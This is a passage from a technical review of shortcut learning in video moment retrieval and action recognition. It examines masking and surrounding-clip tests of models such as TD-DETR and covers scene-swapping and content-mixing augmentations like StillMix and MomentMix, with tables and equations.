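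Moon and colleagues take the results as direct support for their claim that CVA relies on the target's content, and they stress the drop from 21.23 for TD-DETR to 7.16 for CVA with zeros. With noise, however, the two models differ by only 0.06 points, or one query. The claim that CVA depends less on surrounding clips than TD-DETR does therefore rests on the zeros version, which is more open to the hole objection. CVA might instead be less likely to select holes, because its training videos contain many abrupt joins away from the target, which could train it not to treat a sharp edge as a sign of the right answer.

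The noise result doesn't establish that the models hardly use the surroundings. Both models score below the untrained model's 5.68, which suggests that they avoid the noisy stretch. Noise can match the average and spread of real features without resembling any real clip, let alone one that fits the query. The clips on either side could lead a model to favor the span between 60 and 90 seconds for the workout, but because the vectors there match none of the words, it could then select another part of the video. The model might treat zeros as missing evidence and noise as evidence against that span. The noise could also spread through the attention layers and disturb how the model represents the surrounding clips.

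Alternatively, the model may find the hole less easily when it is filled with noise. Neighbouring clips resemble each other in a real video and when replaced with zeros, but not when replaced with noise. A model that picks out uniform stretches would therefore find the zeros but not the noise. This would explain the fall even if the model made no use of the surroundings, so comparing the two versions cannot show which explanation is right.

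### Controls that would decide

The simplest control is to blank a non-target stretch of the same length, for example from 10 to 40 seconds in the gym video, and leave the workout visible. If the model's answer often moves to the blank stretch, the model is biased toward blank stretches. If it doesn't, the model may still have that bias, because the visible workout may affect its answer more strongly.

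Blanking both stretches removes that competition. The two blanks have the same length and equally sharp edges, so only the surroundings, or a habit of guessing certain positions, can make a model prefer the one from 60 to 90 seconds. A model that only detects blanks should choose each about half the time.

Another control replaces the target with ordinary clips that do not show the event. These clips have realistic features, unlike noise, and resemble one another only as much as neighbouring clips normally do, unlike zeros, which are identical. Clips from another video would still leave visible joins at both ends of the target. The tester could insert a second block of the same length elsewhere so that the joins alone do not identify the target, and would have to check that none of the inserted clips matches the query.

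Finally, the tester can keep the target hidden and change the query. If a model picks the same 30 seconds for "a chef slices an onion", its answer depended little on the gym or the woman.

The table shows what each explanation predicts for the gym video. The last column assumes that the model habitually answers the gym query with 60 to 90 seconds.

| Change | If the model uses the surroundings | If it detects holes | If it guesses a position |
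|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros at 60–90 | 60–90 | 60–90 | 60–90 |
| Zeros at 10–40 and 60–90 | 60–90 | either hole | 60–90 |
| Ordinary clips at 60–90 and a second inserted block | 60–90 | no preference for 60–90 | 60–90 |
| Zeros at 60–90, unrelated query | usually another span | 60–90 | depends on the new query |

The first row is the published test, where all three explanations predict the same result. The other rows distinguish between them, except that position guessing and use of the surroundings predict the same result in the second and third. Training a version of Blind-TAN on QVHighlights would show how much a model can gain from the query alone on that dataset. The preprint's untrained model is a poor substitute because it hasn't learned where moments usually occur.

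These controls require a trained model, the existing features and a few changes to the masking code, but no new training or annotation.

### Replacing the surroundings

The reverse test keeps the target and changes everything around it. A model that recognises the event should give the same answer, while one that depends on the surrounding clips should do worse. Zhou and colleagues applied this test to the QVHighlights validation split by replacing surrounding clips with clips from another video. In the gym example, the woman would still work out from 60 to 90 seconds, but the footage before and after might show a kitchen.

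TD-DETR has the best scores of the four models tested on the changed videos. Its R1@0.7 is 46.94, compared with 43.77 for CG-DETR, 41.87 for BAM-DETR and 39.29 for QD-DETR. But TD-DETR also leads on the ordinary videos, so its rank alone doesn't show that it depends less on the surroundings. The drop in each model's score from the ordinary videos to the changed ones is a better indication.

| Measure | QD-DETR, normal | QD-DETR, replaced | Drop | TD-DETR, normal | TD-DETR, replaced | Drop |
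|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1@0.7 | 46.66 | 39.29 | 7.4 | 53.67 | 46.94 | 6.7 |
| mAP at 0.75 | 41.82 | 34.86 | 7.0 | 49.86 | 42.13 | 7.7 |
| Average mAP | 41.22 | 34.78 | 6.4 | 49.05 | 42.21 | 6.8 |

QD-DETR's and TD-DETR's scores drop by nearly the same amount. QD-DETR loses slightly more on R1@0.7, a difference of about ten queries out of 1,550, and slightly less on the two mAP measures. As a share of the normal score, TD-DETR's losses are a little smaller (12.5% against 15.8% on R1@0.7, and 13.9% against 15.6% on average mAP).

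The comparison is fair in the main respects, since both sets of normal scores come from the same validation split and supplement as the scores on the changed videos. But the drops differ by only about as much as scores vary between training runs of the same model. The January preprint lists another run of the baseline, QD-DETR, with 46.77 on R1@0.7 and 42.54 on average mAP. Measured from that run, QD-DETR's drop in average mAP grows from 6.4 to 7.8 points, which makes TD-DETR's drop the smaller of the two.

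TD-DETR's R1@0.7 score on the unchanged videos depends on its two mixing settings, ranging from 50.2 to 53.7 if we exclude one extreme setting that makes the model fail. The table uses the best version, but if a weaker one produced the results on the changed videos, the true drop could be as small as 3.3 points. The figures are therefore too imprecise to give good evidence that TD-DETR is less sensitive to the target's surroundings, though they don't rule out a modest improvement.

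TD-DETR does look better at the looser threshold. Its R1@0.5 is 65.88 on the normal videos and 65.77 on the changed ones, a difference of about two queries. The baseline, QD-DETR, loses nearly three points, falling from 61.12 to 58.29. The first of those figures comes from Moon and colleagues, who list it for what appears to be the second run from the preprint. The mAP at a threshold of 0.5 also falls less for TD-DETR (1.9 points) than for the baseline (5.2). TD-DETR thus finds roughly the right stretch about as often on the changed videos, but a net total of around 100 answers drop from an IoU above 0.7 to one between 0.5 and 0.7.

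Part of that advantage may come from TD-DETR's training videos, which are put together in much the same way as the changed test videos. QD-DETR isn't trained on such composites, which makes the two models' near-equal drops at R1@0.7 more striking.

A drop on this test does not necessarily mean that a model takes a shortcut, because surrounding footage also has legitimate uses, which *Background-aware Moment Detection for Video Moment Retrieval* builds on. For example, a woman picking up a weight just before 60 seconds helps to mark the start of the workout. When footage of a kitchen replaces that shot, even a model that recognises exercise loses some useful information. This would fit TD-DETR's results, in which predictions stay roughly in the right place but become less precise.

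The replacement clips can also cause scoring errors. For training, Zhou and colleagues pick a second video with a similar context, and they say they built the test split in a similar way. If the second video also shows somebody exercising in a gym, a model that selects that footage gets no credit even though the match is reasonable.

Keeping the original few seconds on each side of the target would help separate these causes. If R1@0.7 then recovered, the model had mainly been using that footage to set the target's boundaries. If the score stayed low, the model would seem to depend on more distant clips or to be choosing matches among the replacements, which a person could check by looking at its wrong answers.

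A model could score perfectly when the surrounding clips change and still locate the workout by its background, because the red walls and machines stay with it. In the original video, a model that relies on the room would return 50 to 100 seconds, which fails at R1@0.7. In the changed video, the gym may appear only from 60 to 90 seconds, so the same model would get the boundaries exactly right. Target masking doesn't reveal this shortcut either, because blanking the workout also blanks the room behind it. Detecting it requires changing the scene within the frames while leaving the action as it is.

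## Swapping the scene within frames: methods from action recognition

Action recognition is the task of giving a short clip one label, such as "golf" or "swimming", from a fixed list. A classifier can often get the label right from the setting alone, so researchers have tried many ways of changing the scene while keeping the action, both to test models and to train them.

Choi, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Why Can't I Dance in the Mall?*, measured how often. They took a network that had learned only to recognise places and trained a simple linear classifier on its features to name the actions in UCF-101, a dataset with 101 of them. It was right 59.7% of the time, while guessing would give 1%. They define the scene bias of a dataset as the logarithm of that ratio:

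$$B_{\text{scene}} = \log\frac{59.7}{1.0} \approx 4.09$$

A dataset in which the scenery gave no information would score zero. Diving48, which contains 48 kinds of dive in similar surroundings, scores 1.26. *Identifying Ethical Biases in Action Recognition Models* (2026) tested five models on rendered videos and found that their accuracy on golf still varied strongly with the background, though their accuracy on jogging did not.

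### Hiding the scene from the classifier

Choi and colleagues tried to train features from which nobody could tell the scene. They attached two classifiers to the same feature extractor, one for the action and one for the scene, and trained the extractor to minimise

$$L_{\text{action}} - \lambda L_{\text{scene}}$$

The scene classifier is trained to lower its loss $L_{\text{scene}}$, while the minus sign pushes the extractor to raise it. The action videos had no scene labels, so the place-recognition network supplied estimates. Another loss used copies of the videos in which a patch of average colour covered every detected person. On these copies, training pushed the network towards giving all actions the same probability, because the action was hidden.

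The scene classifier's accuracy fell from 29.7% to 2.9%, with chance at 0.3%. This drop may overstate how much scene information was removed if it was measured with the same classifier the features were trained to fool, because a new classifier trained afterwards could recover more. Still, the features transferred better to other datasets, with accuracy rising from 53.6% to 56.7% on HMDB-51, from 83.5% to 84.5% on UCF-101 and from 18.0% to 20.5% on Diving48. Choi and colleagues report that the relative gain was larger where the scene bias was smaller (a correlation of −0.90), but the correlation comes from seven data splits of only three datasets.

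They also tested the features on temporal action localization, which involves finding when actions from a fixed list start and end. Of their tasks, this is the most similar to grounding. Average mAP rose from 36.7 to 38.2.

### Cutting, pasting and choosing the label

Augmentation methods edit the training videos without changing the loss. The label they give to an edited video matters as much as the edit.

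Yun, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *VideoMix*, cut a block out of one video and paste it into another:

$$\tilde{x} = M \odot x_A + (1 - M) \odot x_B, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_A + (1 - \lambda) y_B$$

The mask $M$ is 1 inside the block and 0 elsewhere, and $\lambda$ is the share of the video that the block fills. In the standard version, the block is a rectangle at the same position in every frame. Accuracy on Mini-Kinetics, a collection of 200 actions, rose from 75.2% to 77.6%. Replacing a stretch of time instead helped classification less.

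Yun and colleagues argue that the block VideoMix pastes in hides some of the scenery and objects, so the network has to learn other cues. But the scenery that stays visible is still as reliable a cue as before. If a rectangle from a swimming video covers 30% of a golf video, the label becomes 30% swimming and 70% golf, so the pool still counts as evidence for swimming and the grass as evidence for golf.

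*ObjectMix* (Kimata, Nitta and Tamaki, 2022) replaces the rectangle with the outlines of people and objects, which a segmentation network finds. It still divides the label by area, so if a golfer who fills 10% of the frame is pasted into a swimming video, the label is 90% swimming. Part of that is justified because the swimmers may still be visible, but the pool also stays tied to the swimming label. Accuracy on UCF-101 rose from 93.58% to 95.12% at the best setting. The neighbouring settings gave 93.63% and 93.94%, and the error bars cover only the random choice of test clips, so part of the gain may be luck.

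ActorCutMix, from Zou, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Representational Invariances for Data-Efficient Action Recognition*, is the first of these methods to aim squarely at the scene. It detects the people in two videos and swaps what lies behind them:

$$\tilde{x}_A = m_A \odot x_A + (1 - m_A) \odot (1 - m_B) \odot x_B, \qquad \tilde{y}_A = y_A$$

Here $m_A$ and $m_B$ mark the people in each video. The factor $(1 - m_B)$ removes the second video's people, leaving blank areas where the first video's people don't fill the gap. The label now comes from the person, so a golfer in front of a pool is labeled as golf, and a network that relies on the pool predicts the wrong label.

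Detectors miss people, though, and a swimmer left in the pool would make the label "golf" partly false. Zou and colleagues therefore soften the rule. If people fill a share $r$ of the video, their action gets a weight of

$$\lambda = 1 - (1 - r)^4$$

and the other video's action gets the rest. For a golfer who fills 20% of the frame, that is 59% golf and 41% swimming, which gives the pool back much of its value as a clue.

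The soft rule scored better than the strict one in an experiment where only 20% of the UCF-101 training videos had labels. Training on the labelled videos alone, with standard edits such as flipping and rescaling, gave an accuracy of 38.91%. Adding the unlabelled videos, edited with ActorCutMix and labelled by the network's own confident guesses, raised it to 42.82% with the strict rule and 45.28% with the soft one. Pasting random blocks gave 43.27%, slightly more than the strict rule. Zou and colleagues credit the softer labels with limiting the damage from detection errors. But the scene predicts the action very well in UCF-101, so a rule that gives some credit to the scene could also raise accuracy by encouraging the network to rely on it, and accuracy on an ordinary test can't distinguish between these explanations.

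### Blending in a still frame

Finding the people is unnecessary if the edit can disturb everything static at once. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Removing the Background by Adding the Background*, pick one frame of a video and add a faint copy of it to all the others:

$$\hat{x}^{(j)} = (1 - \lambda)\, x^{(j)} + \lambda\, x^{(k)}$$

The same frame $k$ is added to every frame $j$, with $\lambda$ at most 0.3, so the difference between any two frames is the original difference multiplied by $(1 - \lambda)$. The movement becomes fainter but keeps its pattern. Training then pulls the features of the original and edited videos together.

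Adding this to MoCo, a contrastive method that learns without labels, raised accuracy after fine-tuning from 70.4% to 86.8% on UCF-101 and from 36.3% to 55.4% on HMDB-51. The contrastive version also uses other clips of the same video as negatives, which could account for some of the improvement. Gains with three other training methods were between 2.5 and 4.4 points. The method has an obvious weakness as an augmentation for labelled data, because the added frame comes from the same video and the background therefore still matches the label. A golf video, for example, is mixed with another image of a golf course.

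StillMix, by Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating and Evaluating Static Bias of Action Representations*, takes the frame from somewhere else. It first trains a reference network to name the action from a single frame. Frames on which this network is most confident go into a bank, because they contain static cues that give the label away. During training of the main network, StillMix repeats a frame $z$ from the bank $T$ times to make a motionless video and blends it into a real one:

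$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x + (1 - \lambda)\,\text{Tile}(z, T), \qquad \tilde{y} = y$$

The value of $\lambda$ is usually close to 0.5, so the still picture is about as visible as the video. Li and colleagues leave the label unchanged, reasoning that a still picture adds no movement and so should add nothing to the action label.

The effect on a static cue is easy to estimate. Suppose every class is equally common, pools appear in all swimming videos and no others, and a quarter of the training videos receive a frame drawn evenly from all classes. (Li and colleagues used this proportion on Kinetics-400, a dataset of 400 actions.) For every 100 swimming videos, about 25 videos then receive a frame showing a pool, and nearly all of them have a different label. A pool now indicates swimming about 80% of the time instead of always, while the swimmer's movements are as reliable as before. This difference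 in reliability creates the gain per example that a network needs, according to Marty and colleagues, before it will switch from an easy cue to a harder one.

Li and colleagues tested the label rule directly on TSM, a network pretrained on Kinetics-400. They scored the network by *contrasted accuracy*, which counts a video as correct only if the network recognises the action in the moving video but not when a single frame is repeated.

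| Label of the blended video | UCF-101 | HMDB-51 |
|---|---|---|
| No blending | 21.83 | 22.02 |
| Unchanged | 36.47 | 42.05 |
| 20% from the still frame | 31.54 | 35.19 |
| In proportion to the blend | 18.82 | 19.44 |

Blending with proportional labels gives worse results than not blending at all. This is the paper's best evidence for how the method works, because the videos in the last three rows are edited in the same way and only the labels differ.

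The reference network matters much less. With an image-pretrained TSM, contrasted accuracy on HMDB-51 was 33.14 with the most revealing frames, 31.21 with random frames and 29.17 with the least revealing ones, compared with 6.50 without StillMix. On UCF-101, revealing and random frames gave nearly the same result. Most of the benefit comes from blending in *any* still frame strongly enough and leaving the label unchanged.

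### Scenes and foregrounds in separate tests

A person's clothes and equipment are also static cues, and they remain after the scene is swapped. Someone can hold a guitar, for example, without playing it. Li and colleagues therefore built separate tests for static cues in the background and in the foreground.

To test reliance on the scene, they cut out the foreground of each test video, mainly people, and placed it on a photograph of a place, a computer-generated painting or a striped pattern, creating videos they call SCUBA. To test reliance on the look of the foreground, they repeated a single frame of each SCUBA video, so that neither the original scene nor any movement remained. A high score on these frozen videos, called SCUFO, means that the network can name the action from the look of the foreground alone. A third test shows the moving person on a striped background beside a frozen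 person from a video of another action. The last column below uses ARAS, a collection of real videos of actions in unusual places.

The table gives accuracy on Kinetics-400 for Swin-T, a small video transformer. FAME is another method that extracts the foreground and replaces the background.

| Training | Ordinary videos | New scene (higher is better) | New scene, frozen (lower is better) | Frozen person added (higher is better) | Unusual real places (higher is better) |
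|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 73.95 | 41.74 | 18.17 | 25.25 | 60.17 |
| VideoMix | 73.80 | 43.17 | 19.26 | 29.37 | 60.95 |
| Frame from the same video | 73.93 | 43.40 | 19.56 | 26.67 | 59.79 |
| ActorCutMix | 73.97 | 45.70 | 19.39 | 29.02 | 61.23 |
| FAME | 73.81 | 48.79 | 21.27 | 29.50 | 60.37 |
| StillMix | 73.86 | 44.10 | 5.51 | 30.77 | 62.49 |

On ordinary videos, all six are within 0.2 points of each other, so the differences that matter here don't show up in the usual score. Without augmentation, accuracy drops by 32 points when the scene changes. Scene bias accounts for only part of this drop, because cut-out people on striped backgrounds are strange in other ways too. Crowd workers confirmed the labelled action in 85% of the Kinetics videos with new scenes, but they only had to say whether the moving parts showed a given action, which is easier than picking one label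 out of 400.

The methods that swap only the scene do well on new scenes, and FAME does best. Both also score higher than the unaugmented network on the frozen videos. Li and colleagues conclude that these methods improve partly by shifting reliance from the scene to the look of the foreground. The training data makes this likely, because once the golfer appears in front of pools and kitchens, the golf course no longer predicts the label "golf", but the club and the polo shirt still appear with it every time.

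StillMix cuts the frozen score to 5.51, but this result is less impressive than it looks, because StillMix trains the network to ignore motionless pictures and the frozen videos are motionless pictures. A network could pass this test by ignoring whatever stands perfectly still, yet continue to recognise golf by a club, provided the club moves. StillMix also does clearly better on the test with the added frozen person, but that person is again the kind of distractor it trains against. When the network had to choose only between the moving person's action and the frozen person's, it was right 85.51% of the time with StillMix, 73.83% with FAME and 72.83% with no augmentation.

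A low frozen score isn't purely good either, because a person would correctly identify golf from a photograph of someone halfway through a swing.

The better evidence comes from tests that differ more from the training data. StillMix gains 2.3 points on real videos set in unusual places, more than any other method in the table. On Something-Something, where movement matters more than objects, StillMix raises TSM's accuracy from 57.49% to 58.68%, compared with 58.23% for VideoMix. Both gains are small, and the Kinetics figures come from single training runs. A decisive test would keep the movement the same and change the club or the clothes. Li and colleagues say they didn't build one because the movement and the look of the foreground occupy the same pixels.

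### Separating the features, and a return to images

Kobayashi, Ding and Tamaki (2025), in *Disentangling Static and Dynamic Information for Reducing Static Bias in Action Recognition*, object that edited frames look unlike the videos a classifier will process in use. They leave the main network's input unedited and train a second network that gets no useful information about frame order. The second network either processes each frame separately and averages the results, or receives shuffled frames or copies of a single frame. A loss pushes the main network's features to be statistically independent of the second network's, and some versions add an adversarial scene classifier, as Choi and colleagues did.

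They tested this on videos that show a person from one clip in front of the scene from another. They evaluated the version with the fewest scene errors on 32 actions for which the order of frames matters.

| | Main network alone | With separation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary videos | 80.9 | 69.5 |
| Names the person's action | 9.6 | 15.0 |
| Scene error | 36.3 | 27.5 |

Scene error measures how often the network predicts the action that belongs to the borrowed scene. It fell by about a quarter, but accuracy on ordinary videos dropped 11 points, and the network still predicted the scene's action more often than the person's. A milder version kept accuracy at 78.0 but left scene error at 31.8. Of the six versions that Kobayashi and colleagues trained, the one whose two sets of features were most independent had the highest scene error, so greater independence did not reliably mean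 less reliance on the scene. Results were much better on the full UCF-101, where scene error fell from 32.7 to 25.7 and accuracy dropped only half a point.

Swapping scenes can also reduce accuracy. In *Seeing Beyond the Scene*, Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky (2025) added training videos in which people were pasted onto unrelated places. This lowered a classifier's scene error from 23.42% to 14.41%, but it also lowered accuracy on ordinary videos from 49.94% to 46.56%. If the scene predicts the label in the test set, a model that ignores the scene will get fewer answers right.

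Scene swapping now works very well for still images. In Roder and Schweighofer's 2026 method, AutoBackSwap, a small network learns to separate foreground from background. For the Waterbirds dataset, it learned this from 287 hand-marked images. A second network fills the hole where the bird was, and training then pairs birds with random backgrounds, keeping each bird's label. To make the task hard, Roder and Schweighofer removed all 240 birds on mismatched backgrounds from the training set. Accuracy on the worst of the four groups was 33.4% with normal training and 92.2% with AutoBackSwap.

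Heavy augmentation with mixup and CutMix, which blend or paste images and mix their labels in proportion, lowered accuracy on the worst group to 15.9%. Roder and Schweighofer suspect that this augmentation strengthens the bias towards backgrounds. That agrees with the StillMix result for proportional labels, but they didn't vary the label rule separately, and their augmentation also changed the colours.

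Two of their checks are useful for video. Filling the hole with the image's average colour instead of a realistic background reduces performance by only about two points, so the blank areas in ActorCutMix may do little harm. Performance also barely drops when masks include some background, but it drops sharply when they cut off part of the bird.

Waterbirds is a favourable case, however, because its test images are also birds pasted onto backgrounds, and because a bird's species is visible in a still picture. In a video, removing the background can leave a golfer with a club who may or may not be swinging it, so the model still has to recognise the motion.

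### When the label is a sentence

Action recognition methods can keep the original label after swapping the background because a label like "golf" doesn't specify a location. Queries often describe the setting, so the same edit can make them false. If an edit moves the woman from the red gym to a kitchen, she is still working out, but she is no longer "in a gym with red lighting". Training on the edited video with the original query would teach a grounding model to ignore words it should check against the video.

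Blending one still frame into the whole video avoids most of this, but it achieves less than it does in classification. A faint image of a gym across all 150 seconds appears equally inside and outside the target moment, so it can't become a misleading clue to when the workout happens. A misleading edit would have to blend the gym into the surrounding clips and a different still into the target, so that the blending itself doesn't reveal the answer. The query would still describe the target, but a model that looked for red walls would pick the wrong moment.

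Editing frames is also harder with grounding models in the style of Moment-DETR, which train on stored features from frozen encoders. Every edited frame would have to go through the encoders again, and the encoders would learn nothing from it. Even when the encoders are trained, the benefit may be small. Li and colleagues fine-tuned UniformerV2, a large video model that starts from CLIP's weights, with StillMix on Kinetics-400. Its score on the frozen videos fell only from 43.98 to 43.24, while the much smaller Swin-T's fell from 18.17 to 5.51. They attribute the small drop to the strong static bias that CLIP acquired from its training on images.

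When only stored features are available, Yun and colleagues suggest cutting along the time axis instead, which doesn't require the pixels.

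## Replacing the clips around the target moment

Cutting along the time axis suits grounding models because each two-second clip already has its own stored vector. *Content mixing* arranges vectors from two or more videos into a new training video that keeps the target moment and its query. If the woman works out between shots of a beach in one training video and between shots of an office in the next, the surrounding clips should no longer predict when she does it. The published methods differ a lot in how much of the original surroundings they remove, and TD-DETR removes less than its description suggests.

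### How TD-DETR mixes two videos

Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025) first described TD-DETR in the preprint *The Devil is in the Spurious Correlation*. For every video in a training batch of 32, the method looks for a partner among the other 31. It scores two videos $A$ and $B$, with $L_A$ and $L_B$ clips, by the average cosine similarity between their clips:

$$a_{A,B} = \frac{1}{L_A L_B}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\cos\bigl(v_i^A, v_j^B\bigr)$$

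The partner is the video with the highest score. Because the score is an average over all pairs of clips, it compares only the overall content of the two videos, not the order of events. It also doesn't depend on the query, which makes this *query-agnostic* mixing.

The new video keeps the whole target moment of $A$. Every other clip of $A$ stays with probability $\alpha$, and every clip of $B$ enters with probability $1-\alpha$, even if it belongs to a target moment of $B$. The method joins the two sets of clips and recalculates where the target starts and ends. It then repeats this with $A$ and $B$ swapped, so each pair gives two training videos.

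Suppose both videos have ten clips, the target is clips 4 to 6 of $A$, and $\alpha$ is 0.7. The expected length of the new video is

$$3 + 0.7 \times 7 + 0.3 \times 10 = 10.9 \text{ clips}$$

One possible draw, with the target in bold, is

A1 A3 **A4 A5 A6** A7 A8 A10 B2 B5 B9

The target now fills clips 3 to 5 of 11. Its centre has moved from 0.45 to 0.32 of the video's length, and its width has shrunk from 0.30 to 0.27.

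Zhou and colleagues describe the last step as concatenation and number the clips in their figure to show the order. The partner's clips therefore form a separate block instead of filling the gaps left by the dropped clips. (They don't specify in the description which video comes first; $A$ comes first in the example.) The footage on either side of the target still comes mostly from the original video.

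In the gym video, the woman is in the gym for five clips before she starts to exercise. With $\alpha$ at 0.7, the chance that all five drop out is $0.3^5$, or about 0.2%. Almost every mixed video therefore still shows her in the gym just before the workout, and a model can use that footage to locate the workout. This may be one reason TD-DETR lost nearly as much R1@0.7 as QD-DETR when Zhou and colleagues replaced the surrounding clips at test time.

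A lower $\alpha$ removes more clips, and at 0.1 all five are removed 59% of the time. In the preprint, this setting gave an average mAP of 46.47, close to the 46.97 at 0.5 and above the 44.62 without mixing. The model can evidently learn well from videos that keep little of the original surroundings, although the later supplement reports a collapse at $\alpha = 0$.

### Tokens made from differences

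The second part of TD-DETR changes the model's input. It subtracts each clip's vector from the next one:

$$T = \{v_1 - s,\; v_2 - v_1,\; v_3 - v_2,\; \ldots\}$$

The first clip has no predecessor, so the model learns a vector $s$ to stand in for one. The model then passes the clips and the differences through separate cross-attention layers with the words of the query and adds the results, weighting the clips by $\beta$ and the differences by $1-\beta$.

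The subtraction is meant to remove whatever stays the same. If a clip's vector were the sum of one part for the red walls and another for the woman's movement, subtracting would cancel the walls and leave the change in her movement, but real encoders don't separate the two so neatly.

The differences also don't measure movement within a clip. A woman who lifts the same weight for 30 seconds may produce nearly the same vector every two seconds, so the differences during the workout would be small. A cut from the street to the gym would produce a much larger difference. Since cuts are good guesses for where moments start and end in QVHighlights, difference tokens could raise the score by marking cuts, without helping the model recognise exercise. Zhou and colleagues note in their later supplement that a model given only the differences predicts poorly, because it has no cues about objects.

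### Which part helps more

The preprint tests each part separately on the QVHighlights validation split. The scores are averages over three training runs.

| Training | R1@0.5 | R1@0.7 | Average mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 61.12 | 46.77 | 42.54 |
| Mixing only | 63.52 | 49.48 | 45.28 |
| Difference tokens only | 62.95 | 47.91 | 44.62 |
| Both | 65.03 | 51.07 | 46.97 |

The preprint's text reports a larger gain in average mAP from the difference tokens (6.44%) than from mixing (4.89%), but these percentages appear to be swapped. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 switches off mixing, and every metric reported for that setting matches the row with an average mAP of 44.62. Setting $\beta$ to 1 switches off the difference tokens, and those results match the row with 45.28. Mixing alone therefore adds 2.7 points of average mAP, and the difference tokens alone add 2.1.

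The gap between the two is small, and other results show that such gaps can change considerably. An $\alpha$ of 0.7 gave an average mAP 1.5 points lower than an $\alpha$ of 0.5 in the preprint, but 1.1 points higher in the supplement to the published paper. Mixing has a clearer lead on R1@0.7, where it gains 2.7 points compared with 1.1.

The difference tokens improve R1@0.5 by 1.8 points, about as much as they help at the stricter threshold. If they only sharpened boundaries, most of the gain should appear at the stricter threshold, so these scores don't particularly support the cut explanation, nor do they establish that the model recognises movement.

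The method still helps with better encoders. With features from InternVideo2, a newer model trained on video, TD-DETR reached an R1@0.7 of 57.23, compared with 52.13 for QD-DETR.

### Similar, random and dissimilar partners

A training example is easy when the partner video comes from a different kind of place. If the added clips show a kitchen, a model can reject them for the gym query by the room alone. A similar partner might add footage of another gym, and then the model can't use the room to tell the target from the added clips.

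Zhou and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the partner. The row for similar partners has the same scores as the complete TD-DETR, so it includes the difference tokens. The other two mixing rows presumably include them too.

| Partner | QVHighlights R1@0.7 | QVHighlights average mAP | Charades-STA R1@0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (QD-DETR) | 46.66 | 41.22 | 32.55 |
| Dissimilar | 47.23 | 45.98 | 38.28 |
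| Random | 51.29 | 47.56 | 37.98 |
| Similar | 53.67 | 49.05 | 40.35 |

Similar partners score highest in every column. On QVHighlights, they beat random ones by 2.4 points of R1@0.7, or about 37 queries. The preprint reports a standard deviation of 0.77 points for this metric across three runs on the test split, so the lead probably isn't just luck, but a few repeated runs would give much stronger evidence. Random partners already provide about two thirds of the gain over QD-DETR.

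Dissimilar partners barely improve R1@0.7 on QVHighlights, yet they raise average mAP by nearly five points. On Charades-STA, they do slightly better than random partners. The two metrics can diverge, but a gap as large as the one on QVHighlights is odd, and it makes it hard to say how bad dissimilar partners are.

Pairing a video with a similar one doesn't always force the model to learn the action. Zhou and colleagues illustrate their method with a pair of gym videos, one with a query about women working out and the other with a query about "a guy working out in a gym". The place and the action are the same in both, so the target differs from the added clips only in who is exercising, which a single frame shows. The pairing weakens the link between the query and the gym but rewards the model for relying on another static cue. Two videos with near-identical queries would be worse, because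 the training labels would mark clips that match the query as wrong.

### MomentMix and short moments

*MomentMix Augmentation with Length-Aware DETR for Temporally Robust Moment Retrieval* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2024) starts from a different problem. Grounding models do very badly on moments shorter than ten seconds. On the QVHighlights test split, QD-DETR has an average mAP of 6.98 for these moments, compared with 41.12 for moments of 10 to 30 seconds and 46.95 for longer ones. The centre of its top prediction falls inside a short target only 37% of the time.

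Park and colleagues also found that the features of short moments vary less than those of longer ones. Their remedy, MomentMix, makes new short moments out of long ones and then changes what surrounds them.

The first stage, ForegroundMix, uses only the original video. It divides a long target moment into

$$n = \frac{\text{length of the moment}}{\varepsilon_{\text{cut}}}$$

pieces, cutting at random points, and divides the surrounding clips into $n+1$ pieces. It shuffles both sets and lays them out alternately, starting and ending with surrounding footage. Park and colleagues set $\varepsilon_{\text{cut}}$ to 5 for QVHighlights and 10 for Charades-STA and TACoS.

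The gym workout lasts 15 clips, so ForegroundMix would cut it into three pieces of about ten seconds each and put them between four pieces of other footage. The video is still 75 clips long, but the query now has three short target moments instead of one long one. The pieces might also be out of order, with the woman entering the gym after two pieces that show her exercising.

A ten-second piece of a workout still shows a workout, but a piece of "a person runs to the window and then looks out" might show only the running. Park and colleagues therefore leave out queries that mention an order of events. This filter misses actions whose stages the query doesn't name, such as throwing a ball. A piece that ends before the ball leaves the hand would still be labeled "throws a ball".

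The second stage, BackgroundMix, replaces each piece of surrounding footage with an equally long piece from another video. The replacements come from target moments whose queries are unlike the current one, so a chef slicing onions could appear beside the gym workout, but another workout should not. The target pieces stay where the first stage put them.

With this source, every piece of the finished video shows something that an annotator once chose to describe, so a model can't find the target by looking for the stretch where something happens. It has to use the query. But the target is then easy to pick out. In the original gym video, 10 of the 60 clips outside the target also show the gym. After BackgroundMix, probably none do, so recognising the room is enough to find the workout.

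The table shows average mAP on the QVHighlights validation split for QD-DETR with different augmentations. The ForegroundMix row comes from a comparison of cutting lengths that appears to leave out the second stage. Random crop shortens the target moment, and random insert places it in another video. Park and colleagues adapted both from earlier work on long videos.

| Augmentation | Under 10 s | 10–30 s | Over 30 s | All |
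|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.77 | 43.10 | 47.44 | 41.00 |
| Random crop | 8.99 | 43.03 | 46.00 | 41.00 |
| Random insert | 8.72 | 42.77 | 45.94 | 40.46 |
| ForegroundMix | 12.21 | 45.28 | 47.69 | 43.32 |
| ForegroundMix and BackgroundMix | 11.44 | 46.88 | 49.57 | 44.68 |

The complete method raises the score for short moments by almost half, though from a very low base. ForegroundMix alone provides 2.3 of the 3.7 points gained overall, and it does slightly better on short moments than the two stages together. Footage from other videos helps mainly with longer moments.

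Park and colleagues add a decoder that assigns separate prediction slots to moments of different lengths. With both the decoder and MomentMix, QD-DETR's R1@0.7 on the test split rises from 44.49 to 48.77 and its average mAP from 39.84 to 46.61. These are the figures to compare with other complete models, but they overstate the effect of MomentMix alone because they include the decoder's contribution.

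MomentMix helps most when there is little training data. It raises average mAP by 8.5 points with a tenth of the training set, 5.8 with half and 3.7 with all of it. A model trained with MomentMix on half the data slightly outperforms one trained without it on the full set. Any augmentation that adds useful variety would probably show this pattern, so much of the gain may have little to do with shortcuts. Park and colleagues don't attribute the gain to fewer shortcuts, since they designed the method for short moments and not to stop models from relying on the surroundings.

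### Splicing the target into another video

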